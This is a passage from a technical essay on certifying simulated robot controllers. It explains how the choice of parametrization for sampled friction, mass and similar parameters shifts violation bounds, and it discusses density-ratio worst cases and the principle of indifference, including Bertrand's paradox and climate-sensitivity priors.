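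They also considered drawing pairs uniformly from the triangle of all valid combinations, but rejected this because it lowers the average dynamic coefficient. The table compares the four methods for their range.

| Method | Static below 0.6 | Dynamic below 0.6 | Average static | Average dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws, no clipping | 14% | 14% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Independent draws, clipped | 14% | 27% | 0.85 | 0.73 |
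| Dynamic first, then static | 1.1% | 14% | 1.03 | 0.85 |
| Uniform over the triangle | 2.0% | 27% | 0.97 | 0.73 |

Clipping lowers the dynamic coefficient by exactly as much as the triangle method does, so Jenelten and colleagues were right to change it if they wanted that coefficient to stay uniform. However, their method makes low static coefficients rarer, because a value below 0.6 now requires a low dynamic draw followed by a static draw that also lands below 0.6, from a range that extends to 1.2. For a controller that fails when static friction is below 0.6, the violation probability falls from 14% to 1.1%. This may do little harm in training, but in a certificate it would let a controller that nearly always fails a 135-run test pass more than one time in five.

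No method makes both coefficients uniform, keeps every pair valid and avoids the pile-up. Two uniform coefficients with the same range have the same average, so if the static one is never smaller, they must be equal in practically every draw. The analyst has to decide which coefficient matters for the failure being studied and check that one.

### Size, density, mass and inertia

When physical laws link parameters, a uniform draw of one determines the distribution of the others. For example, cubic boxes with the density of water and sides of 10 to 20 centimetres have masses of 1 to 8 kilograms, because mass grows with the third power of the side. The moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to set the box rotating, grows with the fifth power. If the analyst draws the side uniformly, half of the boxes have sides shorter than 15 centimetres. That share falls to 34% if the analyst draws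 the mass uniformly, and to 21% if the analyst draws the moment of inertia uniformly. By contrast, a draw that is log-uniform in one of these quantities is log-uniform in all three, because their logarithms are linear functions of one another when density is fixed.

Drawing two of the linked quantities separately doesn't solve the problem. If the side is uniform as before and the density is uniform between 500 and 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, the mass runs from 0.5 to 8 kilograms, but only 24% of boxes weigh more than 4 kilograms. A uniform draw of mass over that range would give 53%. If the analyst instead draws side and mass independently over these ranges, the implied density runs from 62.5 to 8,000 kilograms per cubic metre, from lighter than cork to about as dense as steel. A controller might then fail on a 10-centimetre cube weighing 8 kilograms, which may not exist in the warehouse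 where the robot will work.

A setting can also have no effect. According to NVIDIA's *Rigid Body Mass*, the simulator computes an object's mass as density times volume if the file gives only a density, but an explicit mass takes precedence. If an analyst randomizes the density of an object that has an explicit mass, its mass will be the same in every run, whatever density range the configuration specifies.

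When Isaac Lab changes a mass, it also multiplies the moment of inertia by the same ratio, unless the user turns this off. This scaling is right for an object that becomes denser throughout, but it underestimates how hard it is to tip or turn a robot carrying a heavy box on its back, because the extra mass is far from the robot's centre. With the scaling off, the robot gets heavier but remains as easy to rotate as before. A mass range therefore also implies a range of inertias, and the certificate covers only the combinations of mass and inertia that the code produced.

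### Checking the draws

Reading the code shows how the simulator should sample its parameters. To confirm that it does so, the analyst can record the values the physics engine used, which takes little time because most of the work doesn't require running the controller.

1. Write down the software version, the physics engine and every argument of the randomization functions, including those left at their defaults. Note whether each draw happens once at startup or at every reset. Jenelten and colleagues, for instance, drew friction and mass at startup and joint friction at every reset.

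2. Reset the simulation several thousand times and read the masses, inertias and friction coefficients back from the engine rather than from the configuration. Isaac Lab's own functions read all three from PhysX, so the calls are easy to copy.

3. Calculate the quantity that enters the motion. For a contact, this is the combined friction coefficient. If the combination rule is unclear, place a block on a simulated slope and tilt it until the block slides. The tangent of that angle is the static coefficient.

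4. Plot a histogram of each quantity, and a scatter plot for each pair that might be linked. A single spike means that a setting had no effect or that all runs share one draw. A dense line in the scatter plot of static and dynamic friction means that the program clipped them.

5. Record the same values during the certification runs and count the distinct ones. For a continuous parameter, 135 tests should contain 135 different values. If the program draws friction at startup and runs the tests in ten copies of the robot, there will be at most ten for each shape.

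The histogram may look ragged with only 135 values, but if the range is wide, counting the values below the midpoint of the logarithmic scale can still distinguish the common distributions. For a load between 1 and 10 kilograms, that midpoint is 3.16 kilograms. About 32 of 135 loads fall below it if the draw is uniform in mass, about 68 if it is log-uniform, and about 103 if it is uniform in one over the mass. Chance typically shifts these counts by five or six. With a narrow range, the count can't distinguish the distributions. For the bicycle robot's mass factor of 0.9 to 1.1, the counts are 64, 68 and 71, but the three distributions are then so similar that the difference seldom matters.

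The analyst should also look for missing runs. If a program discards every run in which the object slips out of the gripper before the test begins, it removes draws with low friction, and the remaining sample no longer follows the distribution in the configuration. The log should record how many runs were discarded and their parameter values. It should also record the result of each completed run alongside its parameter values, because without both, nobody can later work out what conclusions the same tests support under a different distribution.

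## How far a violation bound can move

If a controller has passed 135 uniform tests, an analyst can claim that its violation probability is at most 5%. The analyst can't convert that figure to another parameter, because the failure set is unknown, but can still ask how high the violation probability could be under another distribution, given only the 5%. The answer depends on the density ratio, which compares how densely the two distributions sample each part of the range.

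### The density-ratio rule

Let P, with density p, be the distribution that the analyst sampled, and let Q, with density q, be the one that somebody else cares about. Let M be the largest value of q/p anywhere in the range. No part of the range is then more than M times as likely under Q as under P, and adding up the parts that make up the failure set F gives

Q(F) = ∫ (q/p) · p dθ over F ≤ M · P(F) ≤ M · ε.

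So a violation bound of ε under P becomes a bound of Mε under Q. *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems* (Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia, 2024) uses the rule in reverse, certifying ε/M under P to guarantee ε under Q. The confidence stays the same because the step from P to Q is a calculation with two known densities and adds no chance of error.

Suppose a parameter ranges from a to b, with r = b/a. If P is uniform and Q is log-uniform, the density ratio is (b − a)/(θ · ln r), which has its maximum, M = (r − 1)/ln r, at θ = a. If Q is instead uniform in 1/θ, the density ratio is ab/θ² and M = r. With r = 10, M is 3.9 for the log-uniform draw and 10 for the draw uniform in 1/θ, so a 5% bound becomes 19.5% and 50% respectively. With r = 100, M is 21.5 and 100, and multiplying 5% by either value gives more than 100%, so the rule gives no useful bound.

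M also has a geometric meaning. If Q is uniform in g(θ), the density ratio at any value of θ is the slope of g there divided by its average slope over the range. A bound of 0.5% under the uniform draw therefore becomes a bound of 5% under any parametrization that is nowhere more than ten times as steep as its average. With r = 10, this includes the logarithm and the reciprocal, but not 1/θ², which at the low end of the range is 18 times as steep as its average.

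The rule works only if P can produce every value that Q can. If a certificate covers friction from 0.1 to 1.0 but a customer's log-uniform distribution starts at 0.06 instead of 0.1, 18% of the customer's probability lies where nobody has tested, and no number of clean tests above 0.1 can bring the customer's bound below 18%. Heinlein and colleagues found that, for two normal distributions, M is finite only if the sampled one has the wider spread or the two are identical.

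Other measures of the distance between distributions are less useful for small bounds. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0.27 between the uniform and log-uniform draws when r = 10. An analyst who knew only this number would have to add 27 percentage points to every bound, however many tests the controller had passed. Heinlein and colleagues compared five such measures on a set of 25 normal distributions. They asked what violation bound an analyst must certify under one well-chosen normal distribution to guarantee a bound of 1% under all 25. The answer was 0.49% with the density ratio, 0.03% with a measure called χ², and zero, which no sample can certify, with the other three, including total variation.

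Madhusudanarao and Singh (2024), in *On Learning for Ambiguous Chance Constrained Problems*, reach a similar result by a method that is easier to picture. Suppose we keep each draw from P with probability q/(Mp), which is highest where Q is dense relative to P. The kept draws follow Q exactly, and on average one draw in M is kept. A sample of 135 uniform draws with r = 10 therefore contains about 35 log-uniform ones, and 35 clean tests support a violation bound of 18%. The other 100 tests can stay in the sample, since extra clean tests do no harm. Their general formula also allows for an unlucky run in which too few draws are kept. It requires about 800 uniform tests to support a 5% bound under the log-uniform draw, whereas certifying ε/M takes 537.

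### The exact worst case

The product Mε is usually too high. It would be right if the density ratio equaled M throughout the failure set, but for the logarithm and the reciprocal the ratio reaches M only at a single point. The exact worst case is the largest Q(A) over all sets A with P(A) at most ε.

The worst set A* consists of all parameter values where q/p is above some threshold k, chosen so that P(A*) = ε. The reasoning is the same as for packing the most valuable goods into a bag with a weight limit. The packer takes the goods with the highest value per kilogram first and stops when the bag is full. Here the weight is P-probability, the value is Q-probability and the value per kilogram is q/p.

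The proof is short. Let A be any other set with P(A) ≤ ε. The part of A* outside A has a density ratio above k, so its Q-probability is at least k times its P-probability. The part of A outside A* has a ratio of at most k, so its Q-probability is at most k times its P-probability. Subtracting gives

Q(A*) − Q(A) ≥ k · (P(A*) − P(A)) ≥ 0,

and no set beats A*. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from the theory of hypothesis tests. There, P is the hypothesis under test and Q its rival, A is the set of observations that lead to rejection, and the lemma identifies the test that detects Q most often for a given rate of false alarms.

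Lam and Li (2019), in *Parametric Scenario Optimization under Limited Data*, brought the lemma into scenario theory. They consider an analyst who has too few real observations for a scenario certificate. The analyst uses those observations to construct a set of plausible distributions, then simulates as many samples as needed from one chosen distribution. The bounding function at δ is the largest probability that any plausible distribution assigns to any event A whose probability under the chosen distribution is at most δ. If this value is no more than ε, a sample large enough to certify δ under the chosen distribution also certifies ε under all the plausible ones. With only one plausible distribution Q, the bounding function is the exact worst case above. With several, such as the log-uniform draw and the uniform draw of 1/θ, it is the largest of their worst cases. Lam and Li allow A to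 be any event because the true failure set is hard to handle, so the real violation probability may be far lower.

For the uniform draw, the formulas are simple. The density ratios for the logarithm and the reciprocal both fall as θ rises, so the worst failure set is the bottom of the range, from a up to a + ε(b − a). Putting that upper limit into the expressions for the probability of a value below t gives

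- log-uniform: ln(1 + ε(r − 1)) / ln r
- uniform in 1/θ: εr / (1 + ε(r − 1)).

In the opposite direction, the worst failure set for a log-uniform certificate is the top of the range, which has probability r(1 − r^(−ε))/(r − 1) under the uniform draw. The table gives the worst cases for a certified bound of 5%.

| Certified at 5% under | Range ratio r | Worst case, uniform in θ | Worst case, log-uniform | Worst case, uniform in 1/θ |
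|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in θ | 10 | 5% | 16.1% | 34.5% |
| Log-uniform | 10 | 12.1% | 5% | 12.1% |
| Uniform in 1/θ | 10 | 34.5% | 16.1% | 5% |
| Uniform in θ | 100 | 5% | 38.7% | 84.0% |
| Log-uniform | 100 | 20.8% | 5% | 20.8% |
| Uniform in 1/θ | 100 | 84.0% | 38.7% | 5% |

The failure sets that attain these values are ordinary. For loads of 1 to 10 kilograms, the worst case under a uniform certificate is an arm that drops everything lighter than 1.45 kilograms. The arm in the earlier example, which dropped everything below 1.4 kilograms, was close to this. For loads of 0.1 to 10 kilograms, the worst case under a uniform certificate is an arm that drops everything lighter than 0.595 kilograms. Under a log-uniform certificate for the same range, it is an arm that drops everything heavier than 7.9 kilograms, and those loads make up 20.8% of the range in kilograms.

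The 141-metre gap for the braking car was also a worst case, because it was too short exactly when friction was in the bottom 5% of its range. Nobody chose the gap to produce a worst case. Many controllers fail at one end of a range, where these density ratios are highest, so worst cases like this can arise in practice.

An analyst who has only uniform draws can still establish a 5% violation bound under another distribution by running more tests. The next table gives the number of uniform tests, all without violations, needed for 99.9% confidence.

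| 5% promised under | Range ratio r | Tests by the density-ratio rule | Tests by the exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 10 | 537 | 507 |
| Uniform in 1/θ | 10 | 1,379 | 1,316 |
| Log-uniform | 100 | 2,967 | 2,638 |
| Uniform in 1/θ | 100 | 13,813 | 13,129 |

The two methods gave very different answers for a 5% certificate, but they nearly agree here because the extra tests certify a much smaller failure set under P, about 1% or less. Over such a small set, the density ratio stays close to its maximum. For a single parameter, the simple rule is therefore good enough for planning tests, but the exact formula is better for judging an existing certificate.

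Drawing directly from the log-uniform distribution would need only 135 tests. Lam and Li prove more generally that if a claim concerns one known distribution, no other sampling distribution has a lower bounding function than that distribution itself. The extra tests in the table are needed because the tester sampled the wrong quantity or did not know which quantity the customer would ask about.

### Several parameters

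If the parameters are independent, the density of a combination is the product of the separate densities, so the density ratios multiply too. With three parameters that each have r = 10, the largest ratio between the log-uniform and uniform draws is 3.91³, or about 60. Under the simple rule, a 5% bound for the log-uniform draw requires a 0.084% bound for the uniform one, which takes about 8,250 clean tests instead of 135. For a draw uniform in all three reciprocals, the largest ratio is 1,000, and the same 5% bound takes about 138,000 tests.

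The exact worst case is much milder than multiplying the bound by 60 suggests. The ratio reaches 60 only where all three parameters are at their lower limits, and it falls quickly away from that corner. Because the ratio depends only on the product of the three values, the worst failure set consists of all combinations whose product is below a certain limit. For a certified bound of 5% under the uniform distribution, that set has a log-uniform probability of about 31%. The simple rule gives 5% × 60 = 300%, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100%. By the exact calculation, certifying 5% under the log-uniform distribution takes about 2,500 uniform tests without a violation, less than a third of the 8,250 required by the simple rule.

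The gap between the two methods widens as parameters are added. With forty independent parameters, each a factor between 0.9 and 1.1, the largest density ratio for each parameter is only 1.107, but the product over all forty is 59, practically the same as for the three wide ranges. But the exact worst case for a 5% certificate is only about 10% (by a normal approximation), because almost no draw has all forty factors near their lower limits.

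With many parameters there is seldom a neat formula for the exact worst case, but a short program can estimate it without running the controller:

1. Draw 100,000 parameter combinations from P and compute q/p for each.
2. Find the threshold k that the highest 5% of these ratios exceed (or the highest ε, for another bound).
3. Draw 100,000 combinations from Q and count the share whose ratio exceeds k. That share is the worst case.

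Knowing which parameters the failures depend on can reduce the worst case further. If an engineer can show that a robot's failures depend on friction and not on the other two parameters, only the density ratio for friction matters, and the worst case under the log-uniform draw is 16.1% again instead of 31%. The evidence has to come from physics or from analysis of the controller, because a sample with no failures contains no information about which parameter would cause one.

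The same problem applies to noise if its distribution is also uncertain. A force that the simulator redraws at every time step acts like a new parameter each time, so the ratios for all the steps multiply.

### Why no bound holds under every parametrization

No certificate can hold for every way of describing the parameter if the failure set contains even a short interval.

To see why, let the interval run from c to d, somewhere inside the range from a to b. Let p be a smooth density that is positive everywhere on the range and has 99% of its probability between c and d, and let g(θ) be the probability that p gives to values below θ. Then g is smooth, and it increases throughout because p is never zero, so it is a valid reparametrization. The slope of g is p, so by the change-of-variables formula, θ has density p when g is drawn uniformly. θ therefore lands in the failure set at least 99%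 of the time. The same argument works for any other percentage below 100%.

For a concrete case, let the arm fail only for loads between 5.0 and 5.1 kilograms. Under a uniform draw of the mass m, the violation probability is 1.1%. Now describe the load by

g(m) = arctan((m − 5.05)/0.001),

with m in kilograms. This function rises over the whole range, but nearly all of its rise takes place within a few grams of 5.05 kilograms. A uniform draw of g gives a violation probability of 98.7%.

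More testing doesn't help, because any finite number of tests leaves gaps between the tested values, and some parametrization puts almost all the probability into one of those gaps. Only a controller with an empty failure set is safe under every parametrization (leaving aside isolated values, which have zero probability under any density). Showing that the set is empty requires an argument about the untested values, such as a proof that the controller's performance can't change much between neighbouring values.

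Functions as steep as that arctangent do occur in physics, even if nobody would describe a load by the arctangent itself. When a periodic force drives a lightly damped structure, the motion lags behind the force, and the lag changes abruptly near the structure's natural frequency. With a damping ratio of 1%, the lag goes from 45 to 135 degrees, half of its possible range, as the driving frequency rises from about 1% below the natural frequency to about 1% above it. A tester who drew the lag uniformly would put roughly half of the tests into that narrow frequency band.

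The objection is right about ordinary certificates, though. A 5% bound is still useful, since with r = 10 it moves to 16% for the logarithm of one parameter and 34% for the reciprocal, not to 99%. But a certificate can't claim to hold "for any parametrization". It can cover a list of named distributions, or all parametrizations up to a stated steepness, and somebody has to choose the list or the limit.

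### Controllers tested under several distributions

A few studies have tested the same controller or design method under more than one distribution. Those described here changed the distribution's shape or limits. None compared sampling a parameter uniformly with sampling its logarithm or reciprocal uniformly, so they don't measure the effect of the parametrization on its own.

In their 1989 conference paper *Stochastic Robustness of Linear Control Systems*, Stengel and Ryan studied a regulator for stabilizing an unstable system. The uncertain parameter scales the effect of the control signal and is nominally 1. They took limits for it from earlier work by Doyle, who had shown that the system must be unstable outside them. They drew the parameter first from a uniform distribution between the limits, and then from a Gaussian centred midway between them with a standard deviation of half the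 distance between the limits. They estimated the probability of instability for two versions of the regulator, using 3,500 draws for the Gaussian case.

| Regulator | Unstable, Gaussian draw | Unstable, uniform draw |
|---|---|---|
| Low gains | 48% | 27% |
| High gains | 33% | 1% |

The differences are large and come mainly from the range. About 32% of the Gaussian draws fall outside the limits, where instability is certain, which accounts for nearly all of the 33% in the second row. Stengel and Ryan give the true stability limits for the low-gain regulator, so the effect of cutting the Gaussian off at the uniform distribution's limits can be calculated. The probability of instability would have been 23%, slightly below the uniform figure, so in this case the limits mattered far more than the shape of the distribution between them.

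Karg and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers*, found much smaller differences. They trained a neural network to steer a kite that tows a boat and must stay at least 100 metres high. The uncertain quantities included the kite's glide ratio (4 to 6), the mean wind speed (7 to 9 m/s) and the starting angles. Their certificate bounded the violation probability at 2% with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶ and allowed up to three failures in 1,388 simulated one-minute flights.

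The network failed three times with uniform draws, once each with normal and beta draws, and three times with draws from a Pareto distribution, which has a long upper tail. It therefore passed all four tests. The Pareto test was close, since the fourth-worst flight cleared the minimum height by less than four centimetres.

The narrow ranges limit how much a change of parametrization could matter here. For the glide ratio and the wind speed together, the largest density ratio between log-uniform and uniform draws is 1.23 × 1.14, or about 1.4. If Karg and colleagues had drawn both quantities log-uniformly and left the rest unchanged, the 2% bound could have risen to at most 2.8%, even without the extra tests. A wider range, such as a robot's friction running from 0.1 to 1.0, allows a larger change, so the kite results are not evidence that the robot's certificate would hold up as well.

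Heinlein and colleagues tested the density-ratio rule by computing control inputs to keep a simple moving system within its limits despite an unknown disturbance with two components. They produced 800 designs, each using 1,000 disturbances drawn uniformly from a square. They then tested each design on 40,000 trajectories with disturbances drawn only from the square's four corners, which together make up a quarter of its area, so M = 4. According to their formulas, the average violation probability should be about 0.2% for uniform disturbances and at most about 0.8% for disturbances from the corners. The measured average for the corners was only slightly below its bound.

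The rule was almost exact in this experiment because the failures occurred near the corners, where the density ratio is 4 everywhere. Heinlein and colleagues had picked the corners as a likely worst case. The violation probability would probably have fallen instead if the distribution had been concentrated in the middle of the square.

When a sample contains failures, an analyst can estimate the failure probability under a new distribution Q instead of bounding it. Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues (2012), in *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis*, weight each failure in the original sample by its density ratio q/p, then divide the sum of the weights by the number of draws. This requires no new simulations. They developed the method for engineers who want to know how much a failure probability depends on their choice of input distributions.

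One of their test cases is a function of three inputs, each uniform between −π and π. Of 100,000 draws, 614 counted as failures, a probability of 0.6%. They then moved the mean of the third input's distribution from 0 to 3, almost the upper end of the range, and the failure probability rose about elevenfold, to nearly 7%. The largest density ratio for this change is about 44, and the exact worst case for a failure set of that size is about 24%. The true failure set was therefore much less sensitive to this extreme change than the worst possible set of the same size. Moving the mean of the first input to 3 instead reduced the failure probability to practically zero, because all the failures occur at negative values of that input.

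Lemaître and colleagues also applied the method to the risk of a river flooding a dyke. Moving the mean of the flow rate or of the riverbed's friction coefficient by up to one standard deviation greatly changed the failure probability, while similar changes to the riverbed's height at either end of the stretch made little difference. *Reliability sensitivity analysis based on probability distribution perturbation* (2013) uses the same kind of reweighting for a model of carbon dioxide storage, again with a single set of simulations.

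Reweighting cannot extend a certificate to another distribution if none of the tests failed. With no failures to weight, the estimated failure rate is zero under every distribution, even for a controller that fails on 16% of log-uniform draws but happened to pass every test. An analyst with 135 uniform tests and no failures has to use the worst-case bound or run new tests under the other distribution.

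## Whether ignorance justifies a uniform draw

Engineers often justify drawing a parameter uniformly by saying that they know only its range. They have no reason to expect one value more than another, and they think equal probabilities express this best. They don't claim to have found that heavy loads are as common as light ones. If the argument worked, each parameter would have one correct uniform draw, and nobody would need to ask how far a bound moves under other uniform draws.

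### Dice and densities

The argument relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when we have no reason to favour one over another. Pierre-Simon Laplace built his theory of probability on this principle. He reduced each problem to cases about which we are equally undecided, and defined the probability of an event as the number of cases in which it occurs divided by the total number of cases. A die has six faces, so the probability of rolling a six is 1/6.

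Someone could instead count two cases, "six" and "not six", and give each a probability of 1/2. John Maynard Keynes ruled this out in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), where he also gave the principle its present name. He allowed equal probabilities only if nothing we know favours one alternative and none of the alternatives splits into others of the same kind. "Not six" splits into five faces, so it fails the second condition.

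The principle works for a die partly because the six cases are obvious. People also make dice as perfect cubes and roll them vigorously, as Norton notes in *Problems for Probability*, so every face has the same chance. That is knowledge about dice rather than ignorance, and a few thousand rolls can confirm it. An engineer who knows only that a load weighs between 1 and 10 kilograms has no list of cases and no mechanism that makes them equally likely.

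Keynes saw that, for continuous quantities, the probabilities we get from a uniform distribution can depend on which quantity we take as uniform. Suppose we know only that a substance's specific volume (its volume per unit of mass) lies between 1 and 3. Its density is one over the specific volume, so it lies between 1/3 and 1. If we take the specific volume as uniform, it is below 2 with probability 1/2. If we take the density as uniform, the same event (a density above 1/2) has probability 3/4. The blog post *Appendix A. Keynes finds an incongruity* reprints a passage in which Keynes calls specific volume and density "simply alternative methods of measuring the same objective quantity" and says that many other methods would each give a different probability.

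Keynes still thought he could safely apply the principle to a line by cutting it into equal intervals and treating each one as a single case. Ramsey (1922), in *Mr Keynes on Probability*, objected that the contradiction comes back. Suppose the density lies between 1 and 3. Cutting this range in half gives each half equal probability, so the density is below 2 with probability 1/2. The specific volume lies between 1/3 and 1, and cutting that range in half makes values above and below 2/3 equally likely. A specific volume above 2/3 means a density below 1.5, so the density is also below 1.5 with probability 1/2. Both statements can hold only if the density has zero probability of lying between 1.5 and 2.

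Computers store only finitely many numbers, but this does not put simulators in the same position as dice, because the stored numbers come from the number format and have nothing to do with loads. The standard double-precision format has as many numbers between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4, or between 4 and 8. If a program gave every stored number between 1 and 10 kilograms the same probability (ordinary random-number functions don't), 12.3% of the loads would weigh less than 1.4 kilograms. That is much closer to the 14.6% of the log-uniform draw than to the 4.4% of the uniform one. Storing the masses in grams would change the figure to 12.7%.

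### Three paradoxes

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known paradox of this kind in 1889. It involves an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on a circle and a randomly chosen chord, a straight line joining two points of the circle. Bertrand gave three answers for the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle.

- Pick two random points on the circle and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first point. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if the second point lies on the arc opposite the first. The probability is 1/3.
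- Pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. A side of the triangle lies half a radius from the centre, so the chord is longer than a side if the point is in the inner half. The probability is 1/2.
- Pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies in a smaller circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

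Each method treats a different quantity as uniform, and the question contains no reason to prefer one of them. A tester could face the same choice when generating random paths. Suppose a robot works at the centre of a circular hall, people cross the hall in straight lines, and the controller fails on any crossing longer than 87% of the diameter (the length of the triangle's side). The violation probability is 33% if the simulator uniformly draws the points where people enter and leave, 50% if it draws how far from the robot they pass, and 25% if it draws the midpoint of the path.

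Bas van Fraassen's cube factory, from *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), is a simpler example. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres, and we know nothing else about them. If we take the side length as uniform, the probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1 centimetre is 1/2. But such a cube has a face area of at most 1 square centimetre, out of a possible 4, so taking the area as uniform gives 1/4. Its volume is at most 1 cubic centimetre, out of a possible 8, so taking the volume as uniform gives 1/8.

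An engineer faces van Fraassen's problem when choosing whether to draw simulated cubes uniformly by side length or by mass, since at a fixed density a uniform draw of mass is a uniform draw of volume. Suppose the sides range from 0 to 2 centimetres and a gripper drops every cube with a side below 0.7 centimetres. The violation probability is 35% if the engineer draws the side length and 4.3% if the engineer draws the mass. A violation bound of 5% therefore holds if the engineer draws the mass, but the probability is seven times that bound if the engineer draws the side length. The gripper and the range of cubes are the same in both cases, so knowing only the range doesn't determine which draw to use.

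Some readers will feel that a length is a more natural thing to draw than an area or a volume. The paradox of wine and water leaves less room for that feeling. A glass contains a mixture of the two, with at most three times as much of one as of the other. What is the probability that it contains at most twice as much wine as water? The ratio of wine to water lies between 1/3 and 3, and taking it as uniform gives

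(2 − 1/3) / (3 − 1/3) = 5/8.

The ratio of water to wine also lies between 1/3 and 3. In terms of that ratio, the event is a value of at least 1/2, and taking it as uniform gives

(3 − 1/2) / (3 − 1/3) = 15/16.

The two ratios have the same range and are the same kind of quantity, so neither looks more natural than the other. The same is true of mass and one over mass when mass ranges from 0.1 to 10 kilograms. That was the range for the robot whose failure probability was 50.5% under one uniform draw and 1.0% under the other.

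### Attempts to rescue the principle

Bertrand thought his question was incomplete because "at random" doesn't specify how the chord is produced. Specifying this determines the probability. Physical experiments support him. If you mark each chord's endpoints by spinning a pointer at the centre of the circle twice, about a third of the chords will be long. If you instead cover the circle in molasses and use the spot where a fly lands as each chord's midpoint, about a quarter should be long, provided flies land evenly.

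This is a good answer to the chord puzzle, but it doesn't help an engineer who claims ignorance. In each experiment, the probability comes from knowing how the chord was made. An engineer who knew how loads reach the robot would use that knowledge instead of the principle. For an engineer who doesn't know, "the question is incomplete" means that a range does not determine a distribution. In 1973, the physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to complete Bertrand's question using symmetry alone and got 1/2.

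Another way to avoid the contradiction is to argue that one of the competing quantities is basic and the others derive from it. Gregory Mikkelson argued this about wine and water in 2004. He held that a ratio depends on amounts of liquid, so the principle should apply to the amounts. In a glass of fixed size, wine makes up between 25% and 75% of the mixture, and "at most twice as much wine as water" means a share of at most 66.7%. A uniform distribution over the share of wine gives this a probability of 5/6, and so does a uniform distribution over the share of water, so the contradiction disappears.

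But the solution depends on the fixed size of the glass. Suppose a barman starts with a litre of water and adds between a third of a litre and three litres of wine. A uniform distribution over the amount of wine gives 5/8 again. If he starts with a litre of wine and adds water in the same range, the answer is 15/16. All three calculations apply the principle to amounts of liquid, but each fixes a different amount. So Mikkelson's argument also needs some knowledge of how the mixture was made.

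A basic quantity is even harder to find for simulator parameters. The side of a cube determines whether it fits between a gripper's fingers, and its mass determines whether the motors can lift it. Newton's second law works equally well with mass or with one over mass. The side is arguably basic for manufactured cubes, because a factory sets its machines to a length, but that argument doesn't apply to objects that aren't manufactured, such as potatoes.

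The philosopher Nicholas Shackel was harsher in 2007, concluding that the paradox still refutes the principle of indifference. He found that no attempt to complete Bertrand's question had succeeded, and though he allowed that one might in future, he saw no reason to expect it. Shackel's *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2024) offers a less drastic solution, using a more general principle about evidence to restrict the cases in which the principle of indifference applies. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, Shackel and Rowbottom found that the maximum entropy principle, which some have proposed as a replacement, handles the chord no better.

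In *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, Gyenis and Rédei (2015) interpret the paradox as a proof that what they call labelling invariance is false. Labelling invariance amounts to the assumption that renaming the possibilities leaves their probabilities unchanged, even when we assign equal probabilities afresh under the new names. On that reading, the engineer can consistently assign equal probabilities under one chosen description, but can't also claim that the description made no difference.

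We can therefore judge the defence without settling who is right about the principle. Shackel would not allow the engineer to use the uniform distribution in cases like these, while Gyenis and Rédei's reading permits it only relative to a description that the engineer has chosen. Under either view, knowing only the range of the mass is not enough to justify a uniform distribution over mass.

### The dispute over climate sensitivity

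Climate scientists have argued about the same problem for two decades. Climate sensitivity, S, is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Its value is unknown, and in simple climate models the researcher sets it as a parameter. Researchers can instead use the feedback parameter λ = F/S, where F is the extra heating from the doubling, about 3.7 watts per square metre. S is inversely proportional to λ, just as braking distance is to friction.

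To estimate S, many researchers use Bayes' theorem. They multiply a prior, a distribution that represents what they believe before seeing the data, by the likelihood, which measures how well each value of S fits the observations. The product, scaled so that the total probability is 1, is the posterior. To avoid favouring any value, many chose a prior uniform in S. Between 1 and 10 °C, this prior assigns a 61% probability to a sensitivity above 4.5 °C. A prior uniform in λ over the same range assigns 14%.

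Frame, Booth and colleagues (2005), in *Constraining climate forecasts*, drew attention to how strongly the prior affects the result, and proposed removing the arbitrariness by making the prior uniform in whatever quantity you want to estimate. Lewis (2014), a critic of this rule, reports in *Paper justifying AR4's use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity* that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) followed it in its Fourth Assessment Report. By his figures, an earlier study by Forster and Gregory, which in effect used a prior nearly uniform in λ, gave a median for S of about 1.5 °C and a 95% upper limit of about 3.5 °C. When the IPCC restated the result from the same observations with a prior uniform in S, the median rose to about 2.4 °C and the upper limit to 14.2 °C.

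The climate scientist James Annan objected that the rule contradicts itself. His *Comment on Frame et al.* (2006) uses the example of a single measurement of a positive quantity X, with the result 2 ± 0.5. Someone who wants to know X takes a prior uniform in X and finds a 2.3% probability that X is above 3. Someone who wants to know X⁴ takes a prior uniform in X⁴, which weights each value of X in proportion to X³, so 3 gets 3.4 times the weight of 2. This person finds a 7.8% probability that X⁴ is above 81, which is the same event as X being above 3. Annan concluded that the rule's numbers can't be probabilities, since an event has only one probability.

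He also argued that a uniform prior expresses a definite belief, not ignorance, because it makes X ten times as likely to lie between 10 and 20 as between 2.5 and 3.5. Similarly, an engineer who draws a load uniformly between 1 and 10 kilograms is five times as likely to get a load between 5 and 10 kilograms as one between 1 and 2, although the load doubles across each range.

Frame and colleagues meant their rule to report what a study shows about a quantity if nobody knew anything about it beforehand. Annan also objected to this aim, because he thought users want an estimate based on everything we know. *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models* (Annan and Hargreaves, 2020) gives an example in which ignoring prior knowledge leads to an absurd result. A man drops a stone from the height of his head, and a colleague with a stopwatch measures a fall of 0.60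 seconds, with an error of 0.25 seconds. If the colleague treats all fall times as equally likely beforehand, his calculation gives a 16% chance that the man is less than 60 centimetres tall.

The objection applies to simulators too, because we rarely know only a parameter's range. The engineer testing a braking controller knows that most roads are not icy and could look up thousands of friction measurements. A warehouse has a list of what it stocks. It makes sense to check what is already known about a parameter before choosing how to represent ignorance of it.

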